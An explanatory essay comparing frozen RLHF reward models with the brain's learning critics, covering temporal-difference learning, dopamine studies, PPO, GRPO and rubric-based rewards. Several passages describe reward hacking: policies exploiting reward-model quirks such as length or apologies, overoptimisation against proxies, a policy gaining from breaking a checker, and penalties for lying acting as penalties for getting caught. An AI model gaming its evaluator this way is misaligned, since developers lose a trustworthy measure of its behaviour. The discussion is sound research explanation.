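# Fixed Reward Models in AI and Learning Critics in the Brain

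## The comparison between reward models and the brain's critics

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a number, which is higher for text that people would probably prefer. AI companies train these networks on human judgements and then use the numbers to train chatbots. Brains also contain evaluators. Some of their evaluations are inborn, such as that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. Others come from circuits that neuroscientists often call critics, which learn from experience to predict whether a situation will turn out well.

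People compare reward models with the brain's critics to judge whether AI systems could learn decent values. Humans start life with fairly crude rewards, and most of them grow up reasonably decent. If a reward model does for a chatbot roughly what those rewards do for a child, that is some reason to hope that AI systems can turn out well too. The argument depends heavily on how similar the two are, and one difference is particularly important. A critic in the brain keeps learning for as long as the person does, while engineers usually finish the reward model first and keep it fixed as the chatbot trains.

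### A child and a chatbot

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, without correct answers to copy. It tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored high.

A three-year-old has a toy truck that her younger cousin wants. She can keep it, hand it over or throw it across the room. The part of her that chooses among these is her policy, which is technically a mapping from situations to actions. When she hands the truck over, her cousin laughs, her mother smiles, and some circuit in her brain registers the result as good. That circuit is part of her reward function, which produces the score. She did not choose this function, and her learning takes it as given.

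Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, calls the brain's reward function its "innate drives" in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says it covers dozens of things. Whether a parent's smile is one of them, as in the story, is not settled. Smiles might be rewarding from birth, or they might become rewarding because they so often come just before food and comfort. Seth Herd, who has built computer models of the brain's dopamine system, raises both possibilities in the discussion under *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). He leans towards an inborn reward for approval but says he has found no hard evidence for one.

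Rewards like the smile are rare and often late, so a learner does better if it can also guess what is coming. A critic supplies the guess. It is a learned value function: for each situation it predicts how much reward will follow over the long run, and its own errors train it. After each step,

error = reward received + value predicted now − value predicted a moment ago,

and the critic's earlier prediction shifts part of the way towards what happened. Say the smile is worth 1, nothing of note follows it, and at first the critic predicts 0 when the child holds out the truck. The first smile produces an error of 1. If each error moves the prediction halfway, the prediction climbs to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the smile becomes less and less of a surprise. If her mother is looking at her phone on the fourth occasion, the error is −0.875 and the prediction drops to about 0.44.

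The same error trains the policy, making the last action more likely when the error is positive and less likely when it is negative. The correct prediction also depends on what the child tends to do next. Holding out the truck and snatching it back a minute later leads to tears, so holding it out becomes more valuable once the child stops snatching it back. A critic's predictions become inaccurate unless it keeps learning as the policy changes.

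A chatbot's policy is the network that writes its replies. It gets no reward like a mother's smile, so engineers have to supply a score, usually through the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *RLHF Book*, a textbook on the method, sets out three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the policy writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a user asks whether dogs can eat grapes, a reply that says no and tells the owner to phone a vet might score 2.1, while a cheerful reply that says a few grapes are fine might score 0.3.

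The reward model thus plays the same role as the child's reward function. Some versions of the training also add a critic, which predicts the score the policy can expect on a given question. An answer then earns credit only for scoring above that prediction. The critic keeps learning while the reward model stays fixed. Besides RLHF, developers now also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can do the scoring.

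### A small evaluator and a large learner

In its simplest form, the comparison is that a reward model steers a large pretrained network much as a small innate reward system steers a large learning brain. Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes Byrnes's view of the brain, in which one part learns nearly everything from experience and a mostly hardwired part sends it the signals that determine what it learns. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, in a 2023 essay arguing that AI is easy to control, wrote that when it comes to AIs "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes quotes and disputes this line in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

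A small evaluator can shape a large learner. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Its reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were swapped, the same program would get better and better at losing. The trained network holds a great deal of detail about which positions are good, and all of that detail depends on this one-line reward rule.

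The parallel is looser for reward models, which are larger and more complex than AlphaZero's rule. Engineers usually make a reward model by further training the same instruction-following language model that the policy starts from, so it can be as big as the policy. It also has a different target. In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Byrnes points out that a reward model approximates the preferences of adults, which have some connection with innate drives but are not the same thing. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take a few hundred lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows what those lines are.

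### What happens when the learner moves on

Reward models and the brain's critics differ in when they learn. In the standard recipe, people compare answers written by the initial model, and engineers fit the reward model to those comparisons before the policy begins to change. The reward model then stays fixed, but the child's critic keeps learning. It learned about sharing trucks when she was three, and it will still be learning when she is thirteen and a friend asks her to share her answers in an exam. A critic that stopped learning at three would rate sharing the answers as kind, but the teacher's response will correct hers.

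Chatbots also change, though in a different way. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. As this happens, the reward model's scores become less accurate. They keep rising while the quality that people see levels off or falls.

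Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. It is a bigger problem in RLHF than in ordinary supervised training, where the examples are fixed, because the policy generates its own examples and every update changes them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, measures the effect by comparing how well the reward model predicts preferences on the answers it was trained on and on the optimised policy's answers.

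Ackermann and colleagues show that this problem can persist even with unlimited comparisons, if all of them come from the starting model and the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. The fitted reward model is then the best approximation of those preferences for the starting model's answers, but generally not for a later model's answers. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one part of a curve fits the next part poorly.

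Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores too highly, so the policy doesn't come across the reward model's errors merely by chance. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a training run in which the reward model had accidentally come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy picked up the pattern and kept producing it, and the training collapsed. Length is a more common example. If people tended to prefer the longer of two answers because it was more thorough, a reward model may reward length itself, and the policy then pads its answers.

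This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises hard for the measure. Longer answers did tend to be better in the comparisons, but hard optimisation finds answers that are long but not good. Similarly, a child whose mother praises sharing has reason to share, but also some reason to share mainly when her mother is watching. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, though it sounds like a much better rule, because the penalty only follows lies that somebody detects.

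To study this, researchers need two scores: the proxy reward, which training increases, and the gold reward, which represents what people really want. The gold reward is hard to obtain because it is too expensive to pay humans to grade every answer at every stage of training. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton instead used a large reward model in place of human judges, which gave them a gold score for any answer at almost no cost. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and used these as proxies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets the gap between the proxy and gold curves in their experiments as the extent to which the policy exploits quirks of the proxy reward model. Because the gold score also comes from a model, a policy that scores well on it may not satisfy actual people.

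An evaluator that changes is not better than a fixed one by default, because it can drift along with the learner and is only as good as whatever corrects it. Herd gives the example of someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat. They may enjoy it, but they will be very hungry by evening, and the hunger forces the brain to revise the value it assigns to daydreaming. The correction comes from the state of the body, which neither the daydream nor the critic can mask for long. Without the hunger, a critic that keeps learning could learn almost anything.

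The brain's critics learn, but the innate drives beneath them change little over a lifetime. The difference in timing is therefore large when the reward model is compared with the critics, but smaller when it is compared with the drives, because both are mostly fixed.

### Two meanings of "critic"

That choice is harder to discuss because writers use "critic" for both the reward and the prediction of reward. *Human preferences as RL critic values* uses it to mean the learned estimate of future reward. A commenter under the post objected that preferences cannot simply be the critic's activity, because heroin would excite the commenter's reward system, yet the commenter does not prefer heroin. The commenter treated "reward circuitry" and "critic" as the same thing, and placed the aversion to heroin in the actor, the part that selects actions.

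Herd replied that the critic takes part in the refusal. Someone who thinks ahead to withdrawal and degradation gets a very negative estimate of that future, and only someone who does not think ahead gets a very positive one. The two disagree about how much of the aversion is in the actor, but much of their remaining disagreement is about terminology. The innate reward function would score heroin highly at the moment it arrived, but a critic with some experience of the world can still predict misery from it.

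Some discussions of emotion also blur the critic with the reward. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has likened emotions to a value function, which indicates partway through a task whether it is going well. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview with Ilya Sutskever* agrees and adds that emotions also serve as reward signals for training. Both could be true of emotions, but a predictor that experience can correct is a different component from the reward that corrects it. Using "critic" only for the predictor avoids most of the confusion.

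| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Any part of a system that scores behaviour, outcomes or plans; covers reward functions, reward models, critics and judges |
| Policy | The part of a learner that chooses actions; in a language model, the network that writes the text |
| Reward function | The source of the score that training treats as given, whether handwritten, learned beforehand or innate |
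| Reward model | A network that engineers train to predict human (or other) judgements, and whose output then serves as the reward |
| Critic | A learned value function, which predicts future reward and changes as the learner gains experience; never the reward itself |
| Innate drives | The brain's largely inherited reward function |
| Frozen | Staying the same while the policy trains against it |
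| Co-adapting | Changing during the same period as the policy, in response to what the policy now does |
| Outside signal | Information about quality that neither the policy nor the evaluator produces, such as a fresh human label, a proof check or a bodily state |
| Proxy reward | The score that training pushes up |
| Gold reward | The score that stands for what people really want |
| Overoptimisation | The stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls |
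| Reward hacking | Earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task |
| KL divergence | A measure, in units called nats, of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy |
| Distribution shift | A change in the inputs an evaluator meets, away from those it trained on |

How much the difference in timing matters depends on three questions. The first is how freezing an evaluator affects a policy that trains against it, and how much training it takes before the scores become meaningless. The second is what changes when the evaluator learns alongside the policy, and whether the gain comes from the updating itself or from the outside signal that the updates bring in. The third is whether a difference between brains and chatbots here would weaken the case for optimism about AI, or whether that case never depended on the evaluator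 staying up to date.

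## How a reward model is trained, fixed and used

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built in 2022 from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the whole method. AI labs have since replaced several parts of it, and some no longer use a separate reward model.

### Turning comparisons into scores

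OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. Engineers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to produce the starting policy. That policy then generated several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, because nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

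Engineers collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of someone who asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma, who had already left office, while the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Most choices are less clear, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

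To make the reward model, engineers take the fine-tuned language model and remove its last layer, which converts the network's internal summary of a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They replace it with a scalar head, a layer that outputs a single number. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for instance, the summary consists of 4,096 numbers, and the head can take a weighted sum of them. Training then adjusts the whole network, not only the head. The resulting function r(x, y) scores answer y to prompt x. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, partly because training a reward model at the larger size was sometimes unstable.

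Nobody tells the network what any score should be, because the data contain only choices. Engineers therefore need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952:

probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Say a user asks how to get candle wax out of a carpet. One answer recommends scraping off the wax and then melting the rest into brown paper with a warm iron. Another recommends only scraping. The reward model gives the ironing answer 2.0 and the scraping answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the ironing answer.

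Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the answer the person chose. If the person chose the ironing answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If they chose the scraping answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is also larger. When people choose the ironing answer 73% of the time, the frequent small corrections in one direction cancel the rarer large ones in the other, and the gap stays at 1.0.

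The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If 73% of people prefer one answer, the gap is 1.0, whether they slightly prefer its wording or notice a dangerous mistake in the other answer.

The scores also have no natural zero. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions, so scores of 102 and 101 would work as well as 2.0 and 1.0. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The basic model also assumes that everyone judges by the same underlying scale, although annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

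InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons it had trained on, and about 70% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, so this is a respectable result, but it was measured on the kinds of answers they were comparing at the time.

### What the policy maximises

Engineers now stop updating the reward model and start updating the policy. The policy writes answers to new prompts, for which nobody needs to supply labels, and training maximises

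average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, weighted by β. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the starting policy. If the answer is now twice as likely as before, the logarithm is 0.69 nats, so the penalty is 0.069 points when β is 0.1. If it is a thousand times as likely, the penalty is still only 0.69 points. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the policy now writes.

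The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting policy gave the scraping answer nine times as often as the ironing answer. With β at 1, the one-point gap multiplies the odds of the ironing answer by 2.7, and the scraping answer remains about three times as common. With β at 0.25, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 55, and the ironing answer becomes about six times as common.

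The formula works the same way when the gap is a mistake. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the policy moves towards it as strongly as towards an answer that deserves the point. The penalty helps because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting policy, so its scores are more trustworthy for similar answers. The penalty slows overoptimisation but doesn't correct the reward model's scores.

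Some laboratories also update the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model that reasons at length before it answers. For R1-Zero, an early version trained only by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty then discourages sudden changes, but the policy can still end up very far from where it started. This was less risky for R1-Zero because its reward came from fixed rules about correct answers. The accuracy of such rules depends much less on what the starting policy wrote than a reward model's accuracy does.

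### The frozen reward model and the learning critic

For a long time, the usual algorithm for this stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It uses two evaluators, only one of which is frozen.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. *RLHF DECIPHERED* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a series of decisions, where the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. LLaMA chooses from about 32,000 tokens at each step. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so the algorithm has to use a single number to assign credit among the 500 choices in a 500-token answer.

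PPO does this with a value network, a critic in the same sense as in the example of the child with the truck. At any point in an answer, it predicts the finished answer's score. In the ironing example, with each of the answer's three sentences treated as one step, the value network predicts 1.2 before the answer begins, 1.7 after the first sentence and 1.5 after the second. The reward model then gives the finished answer 2.0, so the errors are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.5.

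The advantage of a choice estimates how much better it turned out than the critic expected. PPO usually computes it by adding the error at that step to the later errors, with each later error shrunk by another factor of λ. If λ is 0, the first sentence gets only its own error, +0.5. If λ is 1, it gets the sum of all three errors, +0.8, which is the final score minus the original prediction. A λ of 0.95 gives +0.76. PPO then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, but limits how much a single update can change their probabilities. The value network trains on the same answers to improve its predictions.

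In InstructGPT, the value network began as a copy of the reward model. Training then updated the value network while the reward model stayed frozen. The two diverge because the value network has to account for how the current policy tends to finish an answer.

The critic, or value network, learns from the reward model's scores, so it cannot correct them. If the reward model overrates apologies, a good critic learns to expect a high score whenever an apology appears. This makes it better at predicting the reward, but not at predicting what people want. The critic is meant to make learning less noisy, and keeping it up to date does not protect against a bad reward model.

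The value network also requires a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Training it is even harder for models that reason at length, because they often write something and later correct it, so the first half of an answer may reveal little about the final score.

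DeepSeek's alternative was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and the average score of the group replaces the critic's prediction:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even the tokens in a bad sentence of a good answer. If all the answers get the same score, their advantages are all zero, and the scores don't shift the policy toward any of them.

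The group mean is never out of date, because it comes from answers that the policy has just written, but it isn't a learned critic and carries nothing over from one question to the next. The main benefit of GRPO seems to be that it is simpler and needs less computing power. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a mathematics test, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with λ at 0.95, but nearly caught up with λ at 1. This was a single comparison, on a type of problem with checkable answers, but it doesn't suggest that the critic's predictions partway through an answer helped much there.

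Many recent language models have therefore been trained without any counterpart to the brain's critic. Their training uses a source of reward and, for each question, the average score of the answers the policy has just written.

### What supplies the reward in 2025 and 2026

For mathematics and programming, laboratories now often use verifiable rewards, which come from programs that check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a program compares it with a reference answer and awards 1 or 0. For programming problems, the system runs the code on hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were difficult to check. A second rule rewards the policy for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

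DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because its engineers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This is good evidence that freezing an evaluator doesn't by itself ruin a long training run. The correct answer to an equation stays the same however the policy's writing changes, so checking that answer doesn't become less reliable during training, as a learned reward model can. However, the rules cover only what somebody thought to check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the accuracy rule didn't penalize either problem. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward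 for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek did train reward models for tasks with no reference answer, such as giving advice or writing a story. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with preferences supplied by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The engineers had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, averaged the results, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not just learn to favor long answers. They trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe.

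The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used these frozen reward models only in the final 400, because it had found that training the policy against them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

In a third design, a language model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. People can read and edit these criteria, whereas a reward model's standards are in its weights. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single right answer, but make the training depend heavily on the quality of the model that grades.

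*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the method to train models that write research reports. A judge model gives each criterion a whole-number score from 0 to 4. The system rescales these scores to between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is their average, weighted by importance. For example, a report on heat pumps might be judged on two criteria. One, about running costs in cold climates, has weight 3 and gets full marks. The other, about dating the figures, has weight 1 and gets 2 out of 4. The rubric reward is then (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. The rubric reward makes up half of the total reward, formatting and citations a fifth each, and use of the search tool the remaining tenth.

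The judge may need training too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models first grade sample answers by the rubric, and a smaller judge then learns to reproduce their median grades. Like a reward model, the judge is trained before it starts to grade the policy, but it learns from other models instead of human contractors.

Laboratories often combine these methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a mixture of rules, learned reward models and language-model judges. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check, while judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) sends each attempt at a task to a rule-based check, a rubric or both. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language-model judge scores the attempt instead. This lets training continue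 when a checker breaks, but a policy could in principle gain from breaking the checker if the judge gives higher scores.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, but drops separate reward models that output a single number. For other tasks, the policy network itself grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough. DeepSeek uses these rewards to train specialist models, then trains the final model to match the outputs of more than ten of them.

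### How long an evaluator stays fixed

"Frozen" usually means frozen for one run or one stage of training, which can be anything from a few hundred steps to many thousands.

| Evaluator | How long it stays fixed | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | One stage of training; 400 steps in *DeepSeek-R1* | Engineers, by collecting new comparisons and retraining it |
| Rule-based check | Usually the whole run; 10,400 steps for R1-Zero | Engineers, by correcting the program, the tests or the reference answers |
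| Rubric with a separate judge | Often the whole run | Engineers, by rewriting the rubric or replacing the judge; also the judge's supplier, if that is another company |
| Policy acting as its own judge, as in *DeepSeek-V4* | Until the next update of the network | The training process, and engineers through the rubrics and annotations |
| PPO's value network | Until the next update | The training process |

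A rubric may be revised many times before it is fixed. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a language model revises each question's rubric for up to ten rounds, stopping early if five rounds in a row leave it unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then grades with the same rubric for each question throughout the policy's training, so any loophole the policy discovers during training stays in the rubric.

In OpenAI's InstructGPT method, engineers can repeatedly collect comparisons of the newest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and then train the policy again. In practice, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and only some came from later policies.

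*DeepSeekMath* tested a similar loop because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a newer policy. In each of two rounds, the researchers generated new training data from the current policy's answers, continued training the reward model on a mixture that included 10% old data, and reset the reference policy. A year later, DeepSeek used rules instead of a reward model for R1's reasoning tasks, partly because retraining a reward model takes extra resources and adds complexity.

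A reward model adjusts to changes in the policy's behaviour only when engineers stop to gather new judgements and retrain it. They must either plan this update in advance or notice that something has gone wrong.

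## How the brain's evaluators work and which of them keep learning

The brain's critics adjust a little after almost every experience, so the brain doesn't have to pause to retrain them. The standard account of how they do this is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Neuroscientists later found brain cells whose firing closely resembles the method's central quantity. But some of the brain's evaluators learn in other ways, and some hardly learn at all.

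### Temporal-difference learning

The obvious way to train a critic is to wait for all the rewards and then compare them with its predictions, but an animal would have to wait a long time and remember every prediction it had made. TD learning avoids the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one. If the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, the error is

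δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V is the critic's prediction. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value with each step of delay. The critic then adds α × δ to V(s), where α is the learning rate. This is the rule from the example of the child with the truck, with a discount factor added.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and one step later gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays at about 0. Each trial then produces an error of V(light) − 0 when the light comes on and an error of 1 − V(light) when the juice arrives.

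| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The error moves from the juice to the light. By the fifth trial the light is worth about 0.94, so its appearance produces a large positive error and the juice produces almost none. If the juice doesn't come on that trial, the error is −0.94 at the moment the juice was due, and the light's value drops to 0.47.

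Now suppose a tone sounds just before the light. The first time this happens, the light produces an error of 0.94 and the tone's value rises to 0.47, before any juice has arrived. The critic has learned from its own later prediction. This lets value spread backwards through a long chain of events, so a student can find it worthwhile to open a textbook months before the exam. Mistaken values can spread the same way until a real reward, or the lack of one, corrects them.

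If the tone sounds together with the light instead of before it, the rule predicts that the animal learns nothing about the tone, because the light already predicts the juice and so there is no error. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) points out that rats behave this way with lights, sounds and food, an effect psychologists call blocking.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

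Schultz and colleagues' paper linked TD learning to dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across large parts of the brain. The main evidence came from electrode recordings of single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to receive fruit juice.

At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light, even though no cue signaled that time. Their firing followed the same pattern as the two error columns in the table, including the negative error when the juice was missing.

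A neuron that signalled only pleasure would have kept responding to the juice. The pattern also seems to exist outside mammals. *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals* (2026) reports that reward-related activity in the pigeon midbrain gradually shifts to the cue as the birds learn.

Recordings alone can't establish that the error causes learning, but other experiments have manipulated dopamine directly. Schultz and colleagues note that animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. More recent experiments use optogenetics, in which researchers make neurons sensitive to light and switch them on or off with a laser. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reviews several of these. Activating dopamine neurons right after an action can make an animal repeat it, and silencing them can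 stop natural rewards from reinforcing behaviour. The paper notes that most of this work measured behaviour, which left open whether dopamine creates predictions of value in the neurons that receive it. The paper finds that dopamine does create these predictions.

### Critic and actor in the striatum

Many dopamine neurons send their signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. If the brain has a separate critic and policy (which neuroscientists usually call the "actor"), the striatum is an obvious place to look for both.

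O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, looked for an actor and a critic in the brain using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to neural activity. People in the scanner chose between two abstract pictures, one of which led to fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In a second task, the computer chose and the person only pressed a button to show which picture it had picked. People could predict juice in both tasks, but they could learn what to choose only in the first. A critic, which predicts reward, should therefore be active in both tasks, and an actor, which learns what to choose, mainly in the first.

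O'Doherty and colleagues calculated the prediction error for each moment and looked for brain regions whose activity followed it. Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum did so in both tasks. Activity in the anterior caudate, part of the dorsal (upper) striatum, did so when people chose for themselves, but the researchers found no significant effect there when the computer chose. They concluded that the ventral striatum corresponds to the critic and the dorsal striatum to the actor.

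The scans show where activity resembles an error signal, but they don't show that the ventral striatum stores the predictions, because both a critic and an actor learn from errors. The dorsal striatum may also contain a finer division between critic and actor that the scanner could not resolve. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007), an experiment on rats, led to a somewhat different division. It found that the ventral striatum was critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal striatum was important for performing it but not for learning it. The paper uses the terms "director" and "actor" for these roles. Both studies distinguish a part that guides learning from a part that acts, but their conclusions differ on how much the acting part learns.

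### Dopamine signals that do not track reward

Recent experiments suggest that dopamine carries different signals in different parts of the brain, although for some years it was commonly treated as a single error signal sent everywhere. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one side after hearing mostly low tones and to the other after mostly high ones. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, towards the back, it rose when the mouse moved and hardly responded to reward.

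This second signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in how they moved did not explain the decline. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar tone with white noise, so the mouse made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound. But it stayed the same when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. When they stimulated dopamine release there, the mice became more likely to repeat the same action after the same sound.

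In effect, the signal strengthens whatever the animal usually does, good or bad. The team's modelling indicates that this signal alone could not teach a mouse to find rewards, but that it can help stabilise a good habit once the reward error has found one. A brain can therefore keep learning from a signal that contains no information about whether the behaviour is worthwhile.

Dopamine also responds to surprises that have nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn to predict neutral cues before any cue had been associated with a reward. Dopamine release tracked the errors in these predictions too. In monkeys, dopamine release also varies with how well the animal is doing over a longer period. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance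 over prolonged timescales*, Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026) recorded from 37 sites in two monkeys whose success at an eye-movement task rose and fell over tens of trials. At many sites, particularly in the caudate, release was higher when the monkeys were doing well, even after the researchers subtracted the part that prediction errors could explain.

A more basic challenge concerns the learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice that waited about ten minutes needed only 8.8. The total time in training was about the same. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after roughly a tenth as many trials in the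 ten-minute group.

In ordinary TD learning, the researcher chooses the learning rate α, and nothing in the theory implies that it should be ten times larger when rewards are ten times further apart. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal looks back after each reward to work out which cues tend to come before it. This is a serious objection to the standard equation, but the mice's predictions change with experience in either model. There is much less disagreement about whether critics learn than about how they do it.

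Researchers have also long disagreed about whether dopamine is mainly for learning. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes a rival tradition in which dopamine makes an animal want something or gives it the energy to move. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) reported evidence against the energy version in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*. They found that fast changes in dopamine were neither necessary nor sufficient to set how vigorously mice moved their forelimbs. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) argues that newer findings have complicated the prediction-error account without overturning it. That seems right for the ventral striatum, where studies keep finding reward errors, but doubtful for dopamine in general.

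### Byrnes's two subsystems

TD learning requires a reward, the r in the equation, which the experiments above supply as juice or sugar water. They don't explain why juice is rewarding, or why approval or a warm bed might be. Byrnes's account of the brain is mostly an attempt to explain this.

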